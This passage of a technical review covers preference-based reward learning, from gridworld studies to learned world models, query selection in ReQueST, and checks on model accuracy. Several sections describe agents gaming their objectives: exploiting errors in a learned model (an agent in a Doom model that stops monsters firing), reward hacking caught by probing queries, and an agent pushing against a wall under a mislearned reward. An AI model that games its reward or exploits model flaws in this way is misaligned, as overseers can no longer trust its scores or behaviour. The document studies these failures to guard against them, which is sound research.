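Gridworlds also leave two more gaps in the assumed model of the person. Researchers can include a partial view in a grid, such as a blurred cell, and find exactly when a hidden detail will mislead training, but they can't learn from this how often people overlook something in a real video. Behaviour in a grid is also easy to judge, since anyone can see that a box is in a corner, whereas two careful raters may disagree about whether a robot landed clumsily.

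Gridworlds are therefore best suited to testing the claim that the feedback determines the reward. For the other claims, the useful evidence comes from ideas that researchers have tried in both gridworlds and 3D tasks.

### Learning dynamics and rewards together

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) combined preferences with a learned environment model in tasks small enough to list every state and action in a table. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the transition probabilities and another over the rewards. In each round, it samples a set of transition probabilities and rewards, finds the best policy for them by value iteration, and repeats this with a second sample. It then runs the two policies in the real environment, and a user says which trajectory was better. The algorithm explores while the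 distributions are wide, because the samples differ a lot, and settles on one policy as the distributions narrow.

The algorithm works out which steps explain a preference by counting how often each trajectory visits each state-action pair. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the lists of counts and $r$ is the list of rewards, the preference depends on $r \cdot (x_2 - x_1)$. If two trajectories differ only in that one enters the trap where the other crosses ordinary floor, the preference between them depends only on the difference in reward between those steps.

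The test tasks were RiverSwim, with six states and two actions; random environments with ten states and five actions; and Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Novoseller and colleagues divided Mountain Car's position and velocity into ten bins each, for 100 states in total. A program gave all the preferences, at several levels of noise, and each algorithm ran 100 times. The new method clearly beat an earlier preference learner and was competitive with an algorithm that received the numerical rewards. In RiverSwim, most versions did best with the second-lowest level of noise. RiverSwim has a small reward that is easy to find and a large one that is hard to find, and nearly perfect preferences made it harder for the algorithms to move on from the small one.

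The paper also proves a guarantee. Over $T$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total reward lost compared with the best policy eventually grows no faster than about

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A},$$

with high probability, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the chance of preferring a trajectory rises in a straight line with the difference in reward. Going from a task the size of RiverSwim to one the size of the Mountain Car table raises the bound about 26-fold. For images, $S$ is so large that the bound is useless. The guarantee isn't about safety either. The proof relies on the algorithm trying every state-action pair again and again, because it will sooner or later draw a high reward for anything it has neglected. In the trap grid, it would walk into the trap.

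The larger counterpart is the study by Liu and colleagues, including Novoseller. They also learned the dynamics and the reward from separate data, but they used neural networks instead of tables, planned by sampling instead of by value iteration, and asked about imagined trajectories instead of real ones. The guarantee does not cover any of these changes.

Besides the mazes, Liu and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that has to scratch an itch on a person's arm without pressing too hard. With 80 comparisons, their model-based method averaged −26.9 after 8 training trajectories, against −46.1 for PEBBLE after 100. Each average comes from only four test runs, with standard errors of 6.8 and 1.4. Including trajectories from before reward learning, their method used 2,508 and PEBBLE used 250. Liu and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, using 5,000 trajectories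 for the environment model, and showed an example of the result.

The experiments at both scales used simulated users instead of people, and the simulated user was easier to learn from in the larger tasks. Novoseller and colleagues varied how often theirs made mistakes, whereas the one in the robot tasks never made any and skipped pairs that were nearly equal. The robot results support the claim that the approach works with networks and continuous movement, but they don't show that it tolerates wrong answers there.

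### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

If a robot enters a room where someone has been living and sees an intact vase in a busy spot, it can infer that the person took care not to break it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. Like learning from comparisons, the algorithm infers a reward, but it does so from a single state.

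Call the person Alice and the observed state $s_0$. For candidate reward parameters $\theta$, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta).$$

It assumes that Alice usually picks good actions and looks for the $\theta$ that makes $s_0$ most likely. This requires summing over the action sequences she could have taken. With four moves and 20 steps there are about a trillion, but in a small grid dynamic programming can compute the sum without listing them.

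Shah and colleagues tested the method on six gridworld tasks in which the robot's stated reward left something out. The robot learned to walk around a vase, to avoid a moving toy train, to pick apples because it found apples in a basket, and, in two versions of a task, to put a battery in the train. Two simpler rules, which penalised changes to the room or the loss of reachable states, never picked the apples and failed the harder battery task.

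The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. In that case an intact vase is no evidence that she cares about vases, so the inferred penalty was close to zero and the robot broke the vase. This is the trap problem again, and the diagnosis is certain because the grid's dynamics and state features were exact. When the algorithm was not given Alice's starting position, it also included routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

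Summing over all histories takes too much computation in a larger environment, so Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) sampled histories instead in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. They trained one network to guess Alice's previous action and another to guess the previous state, and ran both backwards from $s_0$. They then simulated forwards from the earliest state reached, using a policy trained on the current reward. If the backward histories contain an intact vase and the forward ones a broken vase, the algorithm lowers the reward for broken vases. Another network learned the features that describe a state.

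The researchers first went back to the gridworlds, where the sampled version solved every task that the exact version had solved. They used hand-written features because nothing in the picture marks a particular door as important, so this check tested the sampling but not the learned features.

They then moved to simulated robots. They trained a policy on the true reward and gave the algorithm only a few states from that policy's behaviour. The table shows average true returns when only one state was provided. "Averaging" is a much simpler method that just rewards states resembling the observed one.

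| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Simulating the past | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the episode | 3,274 | 68 | 99 |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

Averaging had failed in several of the gridworlds. On the robots, with one, ten or fifty states, it had a higher mean than the full method in seven of twelve comparisons, counting the Hopper once, with the points penalty. This result counts against dropping a method because it failed in a gridworld. However, the robot tasks differ from the gridworlds in kind as well as size. A single state of a running cheetah shows most of what running requires, whereas the gridworlds were built around preferences that a single state leaves ambiguous. When Lindner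 and colleagues tested a less obvious skill, balancing on the front leg, averaging produced nothing like it and the full method did fairly well. The means are also uncertain because each comes from three training runs. If runs vary equally, the standard error of an average of three is almost six times that of an average of 100.

The Hopper rows show how a scoring rule can distort an evaluation. Both rows cover the same policies, which hop and then tend to fall over. When a fall ends the episode, these policies score almost nothing, although they looked acceptable on video. Under the same rule, a rival method scored 991 by standing still or toppling slowly.

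Simulating backwards in time also introduced errors that the exact grid calculation did not have. The previous-state predictor was hard to train, and its mistakes accumulated, so the researchers simulated at most ten steps into the past for the balancing skill. They suspect that this limit explains why the cheetah sometimes fell. Random movements made the pendulum fall so fast that the predictor's training data included no balanced states, and the researchers had to add recordings from an expert policy. The basic idea carried over to the robots, but its accuracy depended on learned models. Again, no people took part; trained policies produced the states.

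### Total reward or regret

The third idea did begin with people. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues questioned the assumption that people compare clips by total reward. Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both total −2, so the usual formula gives each clip an equal chance of being preferred, but most people would surely prefer the first.

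Knox and colleagues instead propose the regret model, which compares the return lost through imperfect decisions. If nothing happens by chance, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big[\, R(\sigma) + V^*(s_n) \,\big].$$

The start is worth −5. Two steps towards the goal lead to a state worth −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away lead to a state worth −7, so the regret is 4. If the Bradley-Terry formula uses regret instead of total reward, the person prefers the first clip 98% of the time.

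Their driving example shows why this matters for short clips. In one clip, a car is speeding toward a wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a driver escapes a likely crash with a scrape. If a crash loses 10 points and a scrape loses 1, the totals are 0 and −1, and the usual formula gives the driver who escaped only a 27% chance of being preferred. If the scrape was the best that driver could still achieve, the regrets are 10 and 0, and using regret instead of total points raises the chance to above 99.9%.

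When outcomes depend partly on chance, the regret of each step is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They also prove that preferences based on total reward may fail to do so when people make no errors, when episodes can vary in length, or when each clip is a single step.

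The experimenters trained participants in a gridworld delivery task and collected their preferences. Regret predicted these preferences better than total reward did, and rewards learned under the regret model tended to lead to better policies, whether the preferences came from people or were simulated. A grid suits this test because the experimenters know the true reward and can calculate $V^*$ exactly. However, the clips have to stop before the end of the episode, because in a deterministic task, regret and total reward make identical predictions for two clips that start in the same state and both run to the end.

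The grid may also favour the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues expect this assumption to hold less well where people lack expertise. A person can see the shortest route in a grid, but few people know the best way for a one-legged robot to recover from a stumble, so people may fall back on judging what happened in the clip.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks what happens if people answer by regret but the learner assumes total reward. The learner then fits the advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, and treats it as a reward. Without chance or discounting,

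$$A^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s),$$

which is the true reward plus potential shaping. In the environment where people answered, the best policy is therefore unchanged. But $V^*$ depends on the layout. Suppose the best route runs to the right along a corridor, so that "right" has an advantage of 0, the highest possible, and somebody then builds a wall across it. The true reward would send the agent around the wall. The learned one still gives 0 for "right" and a negative number for the first step of any detour, so an agent that maximises it can push against the wall until the episode ends. A test in the original layout would never reveal this.

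In a larger environment, regret is hard to calculate because nobody knows $V^*$. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which took the regret model to robot manipulation, avoids the calculation by linking advantages to the policy's own probabilities. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness, the best policy satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. Comparisons can then train the policy directly, without a separate reward model or a round of reinforcement learning. So the regret formula can carry over as a way to train robots. Whether people judge robot clips by regret is another question, and a well-trained arm doesn't answer it, whoever supplied the comparisons. For that, someone has to check both formulas against the answers of people who know the robot's scoring rules, as Knox and colleagues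 did in the grid.

### Matching the environment to the claim

Recent papers use environments of very different sizes. In 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues studied human preferences in Car Racing, while *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* studied language models' responses. The 2017 gridworlds are also now used as text. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives language models the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but no description of goals, rewards or dangers. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* pairs its five grids with five office-like scenarios, including a database migration, that contain the same hazards. These two papers test how language-model agents behave rather than whether comparisons determine a reward.

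Open-ended games are at the other extreme. *Human-Guided Phasic Policy Gradient in Minecraft* describes fine-tuning an agent for tasks with no defined reward, using a reward model trained on human preferences, and reports significant improvements. Such tasks are a fair test of whether preferences help where nobody can write a reward, but we can't measure how far the learned reward is from the true one because there is no defined reward to compare it with.

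A sensible choice is the smallest environment in which the claim could fail. A grid whose pictures are always perfect can't show whether people can judge imagined clips, so testing that requires at least a task with predicted images. A dozen cells are enough to test whether comparisons determine the reward, and a larger world would only make a failure harder to explain.

| Environment | Claims it suits | What it leaves open | Examples |
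|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds | The feedback determines the reward; one formula predicts people's choices better than another in a simple task | Errors from images, networks and imagined video | Shah and colleagues; Knox and colleagues |
| 2D control | Few questions suffice; the learner gets dangerous states right without visiting them | Whether results survive 3D views and more varied behaviour | Mazes (Liu and colleagues); Car Racing (Reddy and colleagues; Kazantzidis and colleagues) |
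| Atari | The learned reward withstands optimisation, with the game score as the true return | Safe learning, since losing a game harms nobody | Christiano and colleagues; Ibarz and colleagues |
| Simulated robots | The method copes with continuous movement; people can teach a skill that is hard to put into a formula | How people judge fine movements, if a program answers | Lindner and colleagues; *Contrastive Preference Learning* |
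| Minecraft | Preferences improve behaviour in long tasks without a defined reward | The exact loss from a wrong reward, and the cause of a failure | *Human-Guided Phasic Policy Gradient in Minecraft* |
| 3D worlds | The whole loop works with real people, first-person images and dangers to avoid | The best possible policy; results over many repetitions | Rahtz and colleagues |

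## Training the environment model and checking that it is good enough

A researcher can usually write down what every action does in a gridworld, but in a task with images, a network has to learn this from recordings. Both the clips and the plans depend on how well it learns.

### Where the recordings come from

The simplest approach is to record random actions. Some will be clumsy or foolish, which is useful because people need to see such actions and rate them poorly. But random actions seldom take the agent far from its starting point. An agent that steps left or right at random 2,500 times typically ends up only about 50 steps from where it began. Random actions are also risky outside a simulator.

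Curiosity-driven exploration reaches more of the environment by rewarding the agent for entering states that the environment model predicts badly. A common version trains several copies of the model and rewards the agent for reaching states where their predictions disagree. Rewarding prediction error works less well, because the agent can get stuck watching something unpredictable, such as static on a screen. Neither version steers the agent away from danger, since a model with no data on cliffs predicts falls badly, which gives the agent a reason to jump off them.

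A person can also play the game to provide training data for the environment model. Staley, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Centric Human Demonstrations Train World Models*, tested this with Dreamer, a learner that practises inside its own environment model. In the game PinPad5, the agent has to step on five coloured pads in the right order and earns nothing until it does. The researchers played for between nine and eighteen minutes in total, early in training. All ten runs with human play reached half the maximum reward, after about 60,000 steps on average, whereas only three of ten runs of plain Dreamer did so within 400,000. In a first-person 3D maze, human play cut the average number of steps to a similar milestone from about 204,000 to 49,000.

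The recordings were used to train the environment model. The agent then practised on imagined trajectories that started from recorded states, many of them close to a reward, rather than copying the player. In PinPad5, 3,000 recorded actions helped as much as 6,000. The study shows that a little human play can improve coverage, but it didn't test whether that play helps anyone infer a reward, because the game supplied the reward. Careful players avoid the states that people most need to judge for reward inference, so someone also has to crash on purpose, at least in a simulator.

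Sometimes past logs are the only option, for instance in intensive care, where nobody would let a program experiment with doses. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train an environment model on such logs and ask for preferences between trajectories that it imagines. They also analyse a simpler scheme, in which people compare the logged trajectories themselves. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the return lost compared with the best policy is then at most

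$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{N_p}},$$

where $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions and $N_p$ the number of comparisons. The first term comes from errors in the environment model and the second from errors in the reward model. Suppose each is worth 10 points. Four times as many comparisons would lower the bound from 20 to 15, but no number of comparisons would lower it below 10. $A$ also depends on what the log covers. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the log, $A$ can be up to 100 times larger than with a log of the best policy itself.

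### Three ways to predict images

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularised a design that trains the image compressor and the predictor separately. The predictor is a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier compressed frames (codes) and actions. It predicts a probability distribution over the next code because a single best guess can blend different outcomes. For example, if a car spins left in half the recordings and right in the other half, the image with the smallest average squared error shows two faint cars.

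The weakness of this design is that the compressor learns to keep whatever reduces the error in the picture, which may not be what matters to a person. A 3 × 3 pixel obstacle covers only 0.2% of a 64 × 64 image, so leaving it out may add little error. If the compressor drops it, the predictor can't bring it back, and it will be missing from both what the person sees and the reward model's input.

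Another option is to train one network to predict the next frame directly from the last few frames and an action. This avoids a separate compressor that could discard the obstacle before it reaches the predictor, but the obstacle still contributes very little to the training error. The network also has to generate a full frame at every imagined step, which is slow when a planner tries thousands of action sequences.

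Dreamer avoids the drawing. Its model combines a memory $h_t$ with a random part $z_t$, which stands for whatever the past doesn't determine:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim p(z \mid h_t).$$

During training, the model also infers $z_t$ from the real frame at each step and learns to predict that $z_t$ without the frame. Separate outputs predict the image, the reward and whether the episode ends. Once trained, the model can generate trajectories as sequences of codes, without producing images. Dreamer trains a policy on these trajectories, though a planner can also search through them.

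To use such a model for preference learning, a researcher would replace the game's reward with one learned from people. The reward model could then score the codes directly, which is fast. But if a code contains a detail that the decoded picture leaves out, the reward model may learn to depend on something no person judged.

### How small errors grow

The usual way to train a predictor is to give it a real state and score its guess about the next one. In an imagined trajectory, the model works from its own predictions instead, which can be unlike any input it met in training. Training on many-step predictions corrects this mismatch. The model predicts $K$ steps in a row from its own output, and the loss adds up the errors along the way:

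$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat s_{t+k} - s_{t+k} \rVert^2.$$

Training on several steps instead of one can change which model looks better. Suppose model A always places the car 1 cm too far left at each step, while model B is off by 2 cm in a random direction. After one step, the squared errors are 1 and 4, so A has the lower error. But over 50 steps A's errors add up to 50 cm, while B's partly cancel and typically add up to about 14 cm. Over ten steps, the expected sums of squared errors are 385 for A and 220 for B, so training with $K = 10$ favours B.

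The environment itself can also enlarge errors. If each step multiplies the existing error by $g$ and adds a new error $\epsilon$, the error after $n$ steps is

$$\epsilon\,\frac{g^n - 1}{g - 1}.$$

With $\epsilon$ = 1 cm and $n$ = 50, the error levels off at about 10 cm when the movement is stable and $g = 0.9$, but reaches 11.6 metres in a skid with $g = 1.1$. An environment model can therefore produce good clips of ordinary driving but useless clips of skids, although skids are one of the main reasons for using imagined clips.

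### Why searching finds the errors

Model exploitation happens even if the model overestimates returns as often as it underestimates them. Suppose 50 routes all have a true return of 10, and the model's estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the route with the highest estimate, which will be about 12.2 on average. With 1,000 routes, it will be about 13.2. Searching more routes therefore makes the prediction for the chosen route less accurate.

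Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, so it scored well in the model and badly in the game. Making the model's predictions more random helped, because the agent could no longer rely on one convenient outcome.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists when the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, such as all those with returns close to the best. The only exceptions are models that rank every policy the same way the real environment does and cases in which all policies score the same. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

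This sounds worse than it is, since a reversal between returns of 10.00 and 10.01 would harm nobody. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can look before reversals larger than some tolerance $\varepsilon$ become possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any state and action. The safe horizon is

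$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the designer can tolerate a reversal worth one step's maximum reward ($\varepsilon = 1$), this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A worst-case error of 1% then allows a horizon of 11 steps. A horizon of 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%, so making the horizon about ten times as long requires reducing the error by a factor of 100.

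The formula is less useful for video because it treats a slightly wrong next state as completely wrong. A model that predicts a single image with one pixel out of place has $\delta = 1$ and a safe horizon of two steps, though in practice it may be usable for much longer.

In ordinary model-based learning, these errors mislead only the agent, but when people judge imagined clips, the errors can also distort their feedback. *RENEW* illustrates this with two imagined routes to a goal, one taking seven steps and the other taking three by passing through a wall. With +1 for the goal and −0.1 per step, the routes earn total rewards of 0.3 and 0.7. A person who prefers the shorter route is right about the reward, but the planner will then send the agent into the wall. A person who rejects it as impossible may teach the reward model that the cells beside the wall are bad, and the agent will avoid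 them unnecessarily. Neither answer corrects the environment model. Researchers therefore need to tell people whether to judge the behaviour or the realism, or let them set impossible clips aside.

### Repairing the model or planning around its errors

*RENEW* asks about realism directly. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but in place of each segment's total reward it puts the log-probability that the environment model gives to the segment:

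$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

If someone says that stopping at a wall is more realistic than passing through it, training makes the model assign a higher probability to stopping. To avoid wasting questions, the method trains three copies of the model, and most of the questions are about states where the copies' predictions differ. Each question covers a single transition, so errors can't build up within a clip.

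The researchers first trained models of small mazes on 500 recorded transitions per copy, then added 1,600 preference labels. In 10 × 10 mazes, labels from targeted questions raised the share of transitions predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for evenly spread questions. In 20 × 20 mazes, the gap was smaller (94.9% and 93.2%), and the confidence intervals overlapped. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 labels from targeted questions improved a trained model, while the same number from evenly spread questions made it worse.

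An accuracy of 97.2% is still low for planning. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, the model would get ten steps in a row right 75% of the time, up from 27% before the repair, but 50 steps in a row only 24% of the time. A program again gave the labels, so the experiments don't show how well people would do. The researchers also measured prediction errors and disagreement, not whether a planner stopped exploiting the model.

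A more common response is to leave the model unchanged and subtract a penalty from the score of any plan that enters uncertain territory, again measured by disagreement between copies. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, found that this can increase collisions. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed with a laser scanner. At each step, the planner compared 50 ten-step action sequences. Across 200 episodes per setting, the robot collided in 26% of episodes without a penalty, 30% with a light one and 34% with a heavy one.

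Wang's explanation is that uncertainty and danger were in different places. Once the robot had seen a moving obstacle, the model could predict the obstacle's path well, so the copies' predictions agreed near it and disagreed more in open space. The penalty therefore pushed the robot towards predictable places, including ones close to obstacles. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11.

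The rise in the collision rate from 26% to 34% is not conclusive. If the 200 episodes per setting were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. Wang reused the same layouts across settings, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Even so, the uncertainty penalty is unlikely to have prevented many collisions. Penalties based on the laser readings lowered the rate to between 1% and 11%, and a penalty based on a small network that predicted collisions lowered it to 14%. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better where the agent sees the whole state and costs change smoothly.

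The collision predictor is the closest of these to a reward model, but it learned from about 50,000 examples labelled with real outcomes. In the preference loop, people would have to supply this knowledge by judging imagined collisions. The experiment also doesn't test an uncertainty penalty alongside a good reward model. Apart from the penalties and a small effort term, the planner scored a plan only by how close to the goal it ended, not by whether it led to a collision. This also limits another of Wang's findings, that a model with half the prediction error of another led to about as many collisions (12% and 14%), because better predictions of collisions don't help a planner that ignores them.

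*RENEW* and Wang's study both use disagreement between copies, but for different purposes. Disagreement can show where to collect more data, as in the mazes, even if it poorly predicts where the agent will get hurt.

Conservative planning instead judges each plan by the worst outcome consistent with the data. Suppose the recordings fit two environment models. In one, a route across the grass leads back to the road and earns 12 points. In the other, the car gets stuck on the grass and earns 2. Staying on the road earns 9 in both. A planner that uses the first model drives onto the grass, while a conservative planner compares 2 with 9 and stays on the road. If the grass was safe, the conservative planner loses 3 points. In the trap grid, it would assume the harsh reward and take the detour.

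Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to the reward model and the environment model together:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r,P} \; J(\pi; r, P) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[r(\tau)] + \lambda_1 E_1(r) + \lambda_2 E_2(P).$$

$J$ is the policy's predicted return. The inner search looks for the reward $r$ and transition probabilities $P$ that make the policy look worst compared with the recorded behaviour. $E_1$ and $E_2$ grow as $r$ and $P$ move away from their best fits to the data, which stops the search from choosing implausibly bad ones. The algorithm then improves the policy against this worst case and repeats. When episodes have equal length, subtracting the return of the recorded behaviour cancels any constant bonus per step.

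The method was tested on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons of recorded 25-step segments. It had the best average rank of the six preference-based methods, but on some tasks it did much worse than others. With 1,000 comparisons, it succeeded in 99% of attempts at opening a drawer but only 21% of attempts at a sweeping task, where a method that fits a reward model without an environment model reached 88%. Its success rate averaged over all tasks and both numbers of comparisons was about 51%, below the 55% of a rival method, APPO. On a lever-pulling task, the method made little progress when either $E_1$ or $E_2$ was removed, so the inner search needs to stay close to the data.

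Wang and Zhou describe the feedback as human, but they calculated the labels from the true reward and recorded a tie when two segments' totals differed by 12.5 or less. The segments were recorded rather than generated by the environment model, so the model's errors could not affect the labels. Conservative planning protects the planner from those errors, but feedback on clips generated by the model would still need some other protection.

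### Newer world models

Environment models have improved quickly. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained an agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft using only data from recorded gameplay and from practice inside a learned model. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced the same year, turns a text description into a 3D scene that a user can explore in real time for a few minutes.

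An environment model can generate convincing images and still get the consequences of events wrong. The research that *RENEW* reviews found that large video models tend to imitate similar cases instead of learning general physical rules, and that objects in their videos still pass through solid surfaces or vanish between frames. The WorldModelBench benchmark collected 67,000 human annotations and found that people could judge such violations reliably.

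Those annotations are about realism, not about which behaviour people want. Rahtz and colleagues and Kazantzidis and colleagues trained rewards on people's feedback about imagined behaviour, but with much simpler environment models, each trained for a single task. A general model would avoid the need to train a new one for every task. But a scene invented from a text description has no real counterpart in which to measure the true return, so testing a claim about reward inference still requires a model of an environment that exists.

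### Checks before collecting feedback

A low average prediction error is not enough. The following checks use the environment model as people and the planner will use it.

1. Predict recordings that played no part in training. Keep back whole sessions, because neighbouring frames from one session are nearly identical. Start the model from a recorded state, give it the recorded actions and measure the error after 1, 10 and 50 steps. Then compare rankings as well as errors. If the model predicts returns of 12 and 10 for two action sequences that really earn 7 and 9, a planner will choose the worse one.

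2. Let someone play inside the model and try to break it. They should drive into walls, turn in a full circle to see whether the same road is still there, and repeat any action that produces something odd. A player looks for errors much as a planner does, and can notice a vanished obstacle that barely changes the average error.

3. Count the dangerous events in the recordings, and test the model on ones that it hasn't seen. Start it just before 100 real crashes and see how many it predicts. Even if it predicts all 100, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Near misses belong in the test too, because a model that predicts a crash every time would pass without them.

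4. Check that predictions stay coherent for as long as the longest clip and the longest plan. A model that is reliable for 20 steps can't support a 100-step plan, even if the agent replans often, because the later steps still affect which plan wins. This test should include the planner's own action sequences, executed in the real environment or a safe copy of it and scored with the same reward model in both places. If predicted returns exceed actual ones by 1 point for random sequences and by 6 for planned ones, the planner is exploiting the model. The researcher should then shorten the plans or collect recordings where the predictions failed before asking people about any more clips.

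## Choosing which imagined behaviour to show people

An environment model that passes these checks can generate far more clips than anyone has time to watch. Most clips of a car on a straight road would be useless as queries (the clips, or pairs of clips, that a person judges), because the reward model already scores such driving correctly. The learner needs a way to pick the few clips that will improve the reward model.

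In principle, the agent should pick the query with the highest value of information, which is the expected gain in true return from replanning after the person answers. In the trap grid, if the harsh and mild rewards are equally likely, the shortcut is worth −4.2 on average, so the agent takes the detour and earns 0.4. If a person first says which reward is correct, the agent earns 0.4 when the trap is bad and 0.8 when it is harmless, an average of 0.6. The query is therefore worth 0.2 points. A query whose answer would not change the agent's route has no value, however unsure the agent is about the answer.

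Reddy and colleagues consider the value of information intractable to calculate for a car driven from images. The calculation requires averaging over all the trajectories that might follow from each updated reward model, and the learner may not know where the agent will eventually work. Researchers instead use an acquisition function, a score that is easier to compute and roughly tracks the value of information.

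### How ReQueST constructs a clip

The reward model in ReQueST is a classifier. For each transition from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$, it predicts the probability that a person would label the transition good, unsafe or neutral, and multiplies each probability by a fixed reward for that label:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c, \qquad p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i.$$

The probabilities are averages over $m = 4$ networks, which train on the same labels but start from different random weights. ReQueST learns from these labels which transitions are unsafe, but the researcher decides how much that matters by setting a reward for each class. Reddy and colleagues set the rewards for good, unsafe and neutral transitions to 10, −1 and 0 in Car Racing, so that the car would not drive too timidly, and to 1, −10 and 0 in a navigation task with a trap. A transition that is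 20% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe is therefore worth 1.9 in Car Racing and −0.8 in the navigation task.

ReQueST uses four acquisition functions and builds a separate clip $\tau$ for each. One looks for disagreement between the networks. It gives each transition the score

$$u = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\sum_{c} p_i(c)\,\ln\frac{p_i(c)}{p(c)},$$

and $J_u(\tau)$ is the average of $u$ over the clip. The inner sum, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if a network's prediction equals the average, and grows as the two move apart. Suppose two networks put the chance of "unsafe" at 90% and the other two put it at 10%, with "neutral" making up the rest. The average is 50%, and the transition scores 0.37. If all four networks say 50%, it scores zero. The function therefore looks for cases where the networks disagree, rather than cases that they all consider a toss-up.

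Another function, $J_+(\tau) = \sum \hat r(s,a,s')$, selects the clip with the highest predicted reward. If the person labels that clip unsafe or neutral, they have caught an instance of reward hacking before any agent acted on it. The opposite function, $J_-(\tau) = -J_+(\tau)$, selects the clip with the lowest predicted reward. Unsafe states are rare in ordinary behaviour, so this function adds examples of them and lets the person check the reward model's predictions about what is unsafe. Reddy and colleagues don't regard $J_-$ as an approximation to the value of information, but they found it useful in practice.

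The remaining function looks for novelty, whatever the predicted reward. It compares every frame $x$ of the new clip with every frame $y$ of each labelled clip and gives the pair a score of

$$-e^{-\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert},$$

where $f$ is the encoder that compresses an image. The function $J_n(\tau)$ is the average of these scores, taken over the pairs of frames and then over the labelled clips. Two identical frames score −1, and two very different ones score almost 0. Once a clip is clearly unlike the old ones, making it stranger still gains very little. Novelty helps most early in training, when disagreement between the networks is a poor guide to what they don't know.

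Maximising any of these scores freely could produce a meaningless picture, so ReQueST also rewards clips that the environment model considers likely:

$$\max_{\tau} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

The probability $p(\tau)$ combines the probabilities of the starting state and of each transition. Suppose a clip of a skid has $J = 1$ and $\log p = -5$, while a clip in which the car jumps across the map has $J = 3$ and $\log p = -50$. If clips are scored by $J + \lambda \log p$, then with $\lambda = 0$ the jump scores 3 and the skid scores 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the jump scores −2 and the skid scores 0.5. The skid scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.044.

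ReQueST searches for the best clip by starting from a rough one and repeatedly adjusting it in whichever direction raises the total. For images, it adjusts the compressed codes instead of the pixels, which keeps even the most unusual clips looking somewhat like pictures. With $\lambda = 0$, it can choose every state in the clip independently, whether or not one could follow from another. At the opposite extreme, which Reddy and colleagues write as $\lambda = \infty$, ReQueST chooses only the actions, and sometimes the starting state, while the environment model generates the remaining states. Such a clip can still be unusual, because ReQueST can choose any actions, however reckless, that raise the acquisition function's value.

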